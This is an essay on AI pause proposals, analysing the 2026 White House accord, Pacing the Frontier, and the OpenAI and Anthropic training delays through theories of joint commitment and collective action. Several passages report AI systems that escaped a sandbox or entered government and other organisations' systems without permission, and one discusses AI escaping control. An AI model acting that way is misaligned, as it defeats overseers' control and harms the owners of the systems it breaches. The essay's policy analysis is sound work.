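| Open letter, March 2023 | Over 30,000 signatories | AI laboratories, or else governments | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular |
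| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Scientists and public figures | Not stated | Ban the development of superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,386 employees | The US government | Support work on tools for pacing | No set time | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular |
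| Amodei, September 2026 | The head of Anthropic | Anthropic, then other companies, then governments | Let in evaluators and agree on limits | Long enough to make models safe | Outside evaluators | Anthropic, for its own promise |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Trump and six company leaders | Frontier AI companies | Set up four layers of control | During training and use | Company staff, outside auditors and boards | Each company, but only morally |
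| Amodei, November 2026 | The head of Anthropic | American legislators, with Anthropic starting early | Pass five kinds of rule | 60 to 90 days per model for the speed limit, or longer if an agency decides | Government or licensed testers, and evaluators | Companies at fault, in court |

### Did the six companies commit themselves together?

Gilbert's theory of joint commitment requires the parties to openly express their readiness to be committed together. The accord easily meets this part of the test if signing counts as such an expression. The leaders signed at one table and Trump published the signatures, so each leader knows that the others signed and that they all know this.

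But people can sign the same page without making a joint commitment. Suppose six neighbours sign a notice saying that every household should have a smoke alarm. Each may only have resolved to keep one in her own house. In that case, if one of them later removes her alarm, the others may think her foolish, but she hasn't let them down. It would be different if they lived in a terrace and signed because a fire in one house could burn all six.

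The AI companies are more like the people in the terrace. A disaster at one company could bring harsh laws, or something worse, on all of them. They also agreed to set standards at joint meetings, which no company can hold by itself. If Meta dropped its outside auditor next spring, Google could fairly complain that Meta had broken their shared agreement. So the accord is probably a joint commitment, though a narrow one. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI promised separately to let in evaluators, so either can end its arrangement without asking the other.

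The signatories disagree about what should come next. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. This disagreement doesn't undo the commitment, because on Gilbert's theory people are committed to what they openly agreed, whatever each privately hoped for. But they agreed to audits and meetings, so a company that speeds up development hasn't broken the accord.

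It is also unclear to whom the companies owe what Trump called a "morally binding" promise. On Gilbert's theory they owe it to each other, and perhaps to Trump, who signed too. Someone harmed by an unaudited model could therefore complain about the harm, but not that the company had broken a promise to her. The signatories also can't keep the whole promise by themselves, because a chief executive usually needs the board's vote to create an independent board committee.

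### What 1,386 signatures make public

John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Half the engineers at a laboratory might think their work is moving too fast while each believes she is almost alone. They could learn the true figure from a survey, but each might still wonder whether her colleagues had read it. A public list of names removes much of this doubt. An engineer at OpenAI can see that her company's chief scientist signed, and she knows that engineers at Google can see it too. If she wants to discuss a slowdown with them, she no longer has to find out first whether the idea will seem odd.

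The list makes it common knowledge that many people in the industry think they may need tools for slowing down, but it doesn't show what their companies will do. In a stag hunt, a developer needs to know whether its rival will slow down, and knowing that some of the rival's staff would like to is much weaker evidence. Some of the comments beside the signatures even give a reason for distrust. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If everyone reads and believes this, they will all know that nobody expects anyone else to go first.

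The signatories may be jointly committed to the request itself. If one of them told Congress that pacing was nonsense, the others could ask why she had signed. But they haven't promised to do anything if the government refuses, such as stopping work on automated AI research. Schulman also wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Such a plan, with roles for particular companies, would bring them closer to a shared intention to pace.

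### Two companies slow down

In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment. In September, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most advanced models, after disclosing that AI agents had entered government websites without permission. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes OpenAI as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Days later, OpenAI also delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

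Anthropic followed on 30 November. It had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building its next model, until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that no security incident prompted this. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Parekh adds that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

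Both companies were refraining by Clarke's conditions, since they could have continued training and chose not to because of the danger. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September, but that doesn't count as refraining because the reason was a shortage of computing power.

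When one company holds back, humanity as a whole has not yet done so. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose when to stop and on what terms, and neither required its rivals to stop too. Their delays may not overlap, and even if they do, other developers can carry on. Altman had told his staff in September that he might coordinate a pause with rival laboratories, which would have been closer to a joint decision.

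Some people doubt that the companies are slowing down. The LessWrong post *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) points out that after agreeing to slow down, the companies released models that seemed to beat their previous best results. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company may have trained its model before the agreement, and outsiders can't tell whether it did without evaluators inside the company.

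Two of Amodei's numbers roughly indicate how much Anthropic's restraint depends on other companies. Anthropic will wait 14 days by itself, but Amodei wants a law that makes everyone wait 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares him to a man driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85. Häggström calculates that if AI is six generations away from escaping control, waiting 14 days per generation adds only 84 days. On the same assumption, the legal waiting period would add 360 to 540 days.

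Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By that standard, the law might provide just enough time, while Anthropic's own waiting period provides far too little. Both estimates of the delay are probably too high, because they assume that nobody makes progress during the wait, when researchers could keep using older models.

Häggström wants companies to stop building advanced AI unconditionally, a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), which the writer Scott Alexander opposes. Häggström argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay its destruction. If he is right about the danger, a company can't justify continuing on the grounds that a rival might carry on, but the danger would not end until rivals or governments also acted.

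### A demand that somebody could obey

"Humanity should pause AI" can't guide anyone until it says who should do what. One version, with numbers chosen only as examples, might be:

- *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI:* if the other four accept the same terms, wait at least 90 days before using any model above an agreed level of capability to build its successor. Outside evaluators check this, and the wait ends when they confirm that the model's safeguards work.
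- *The US Congress:* if any of the five hasn't accepted within six months, make the terms law, have a government agency enforce them, and review the law every two years.
- *The American and Chinese governments:* if each lets the other's inspectors into its largest data centres, allow no training run above an agreed size. The limit lapses after two years unless both renew it.
- *Chip makers:* if the two governments agree on such a limit, sell advanced chips only to sites that the inspectors can visit, for as long as the limit lasts.

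The dentist in Lima isn't on the list, because nobody needs her to stop doing anything.

If everyone's duty under these demands depends on someone else acting first, everyone can comply by doing nothing, like the three friends who sat down beside the car. Treaties often deal with this by taking effect only when enough countries have joined. The Montreal Protocol, for example, needed at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's use of the chemicals it controlled. The five companies could similarly leave signed acceptances with a government, and the terms would take effect when the fifth arrived. Until then, each company would only have to say what it would do if the others did the same.

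OpenAI has taken a step in this direction with *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far superintelligence gets ahead of people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to commit to this. A rival could make the same commitment in one sentence, but without an agreed test for what counts as surrendering control, nobody could tell whether either company had kept its word.

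The end of a pause needs as much thought as its beginning. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves the next step once it is safe. Inspectors may be able to enforce a red light by counting chips, but to give a green light they also have to judge whether a particular system is safe, which may require them to see algorithms that rival countries don't want to share. A two-year limit would keep a pause from becoming permanent by accident, but it might run out just when the danger was greatest.

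### Keeping the "we"

A list of conditional demands is unlikely to draw many people to a demonstration. Someone who hears that humanity must choose its future may feel that the choice is partly hers, while a 90-day waiting period sounds like a matter for lawyers. Bacharach's work on team reasoning gives this worry some support, because he argues that people look for the best joint plan only when they see themselves as members of a group.

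But people making a demand can say "we" without meaning everyone. In 1977 campaigners began to boycott Nestlé over the way it sold baby milk in poor countries. They suspended the boycott in 1984, after Nestlé agreed to follow the World Health Organization's code on marketing it, and resumed in 1988 because they thought Nestlé was breaking the code. The campaigners could feel strongly that they were acting together while attributing the sales to Nestlé rather than to humanity. Because they named a company and a practice, they also knew what would count as success. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* use "we" in the same way when they write "We request" and then name the US government.

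A demand can also name too few actors. In *Pause OpenAI, now*, the AI critic Marcus (2026) singles out OpenAI because he thinks it is untrustworthy and has poor judgement. That makes sense as a complaint about the company, but if the danger comes from the technology, pausing only OpenAI would leave other companies free to build it and take OpenAI's customers.

### The case against a pause

Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed otherwise. So he thinks Anthropic could stop, but that getting everyone to stop is infeasible. Anthropic's promise depends on its own beliefs, so outsiders would find it hard to show that the time to stop had come.

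He also thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because nobody would have known how to use the time. He argues that models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, and compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He may be right about the experiments, but the people who signed the 2023 letter also wanted time to develop shared safety rules and government oversight. Three years later, 1,386 employees, including Amodei, wrote that the world still lacked the tools for pacing AI.

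Amodei's other reason for carrying on is that Anthropic's example makes its rivals more careful. He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence. Both effects could be real, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure which is larger.

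Another argument is that a pause might never end. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), the writer argues that rapid progress depends on a huge flow of investment that would be difficult to restart, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period with little money or interest. The writer thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction.

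Suppose that a pause would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 6% but had a 5% chance of becoming permanent. If never having superintelligence is as bad as extinction, the pause is slightly worse than carrying on, because the chance of one or the other is 10.7% (5% plus 95% of 6%). If never having superintelligence is half as bad, the pause is better, because the total is equivalent to an 8.2% chance of extinction. Most people would probably consider a world without superintelligence, which is the world they grew up in, much less than half as bad as extinction.

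The prediction about investors is also doubtful. According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its plans, including the delay. A six-week delay at one company is very different from a worldwide ban, but it evidently didn't frighten investors away. If AI is as valuable as the post assumes, they would have good reason to come back when a ban ended, though that might take years, as it did after the AI winters of the 1970s and 1980s.

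Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is giving only his own views, is more sympathetic to restraint. He argues that if people can't make the next generation of AI safe without more time, and won't take more time, their plan for that situation is to die. He therefore thinks there is a strong case for "building the brakes", though he is fairly pessimistic that countries will use them well.

He raises the problem that inspectors can find large groups of chips much more easily than they can find new ideas. Suppose that training a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips, and inspectors could overlook a site with 5,000. If, every year, better methods halve the number of chips needed, a hidden site could train the system after about 4.3 years. If each halving takes two years, it could do so after about 8.6 years. So a ban that covers only chips will eventually stop working, whatever end date the governments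 choose.

Carlsmith also thinks restraint could do more harm than good. An international body that controls all frontier AI would concentrate power, and a badly designed agreement could give authoritarian governments an advantage. Clumsy rules might turn the public against safety measures. Chips and ideas might accumulate during a pause, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. These are reasons to design an agreement carefully, and some could be reasons to reject a particular one. But someone who rejects every agreement still has to say what to do if people's survival depends on having more time.

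### If one person owned every laboratory

If one careful person owned every AI laboratory and chip factory in the world, she wouldn't have to ask whether authoritarian states would build AI first, whether rivals would keep their promises, or whether inspectors could catch them cheating. Those questions are about collective agency. She would still have to ask how likely a disaster was, what her researchers could learn in an extra year, and how many people would die while waiting for cures. A theory of group action can't settle disputes about these questions, which concern risk and what people value.

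Häggström and Amodei disagree mainly about risk. If they agreed about how near the danger was, they might agree about whether to pause. Their disagreement about the 14 days is also partly about agency, because Amodei would have companies wait longer if the law bound all of them. The prediction of an AI winter depends on agency as well, since thousands of investors might each decide to leave during a pause, while a single owner could keep paying her researchers.

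Carlsmith's worry about concentrated power doesn't fit either group, because he is worried about owners like her. A body that can decide about AI for everyone would make it easier to stop a dangerous project, but whoever controls that body could also use it to build AI that serves themselves.

### Who reports to whom

Companies and governments that share control of AI also need a way to share responsibility for it. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a laboratory and wipes a hospital's records. If each safety task was assigned to a particular person or team, investigators can ask who was supposed to monitor the agent, who checked the monitoring, and who could have shut it down. The White House accord assigns several of these tasks within each company, but according to Mascellino, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. Under Amodei's proposed law, government or licensed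 testers could block a release or internal training, so the company wouldn't make the final decision.

Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that companies should be liable, in proportion to their fault, for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying AI laws shouldn't protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability alone can't ensure safety, because companies' incentives don't line up with it. A company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, and nobody can sue after human extinction.

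Outside evaluators can help only if they can report bad news without hurting their own prospects. Karpf doubts that they will report it if they hope to work for the company they are evaluating. A government agency could reduce this problem by choosing the evaluators, paying them from a fee on all frontier developers, and barring them, for some years after an evaluation, from working for the company they evaluated.

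Companies also need a reason to report what goes wrong. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents of their own. If reporting is voluntary, the company that reports most honestly may look the most dangerous. Nick Reese, a former US Department of Homeland Security official, suggested to the Associated Press that people should judge AI as they judge airlines, by whether it avoids crashes. Airlines became safer partly because people in aviation report their mistakes. In the United States they can do so confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, and the regulator generally won't punish an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days.

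An incident at one AI company may be a warning to the others. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could let each government warn the other. Three companies could each notice something that looked harmless, just as each cheque in the Bank of New England case was too small to report. Somebody outside the companies would have to receive all their reports and look for the pattern.
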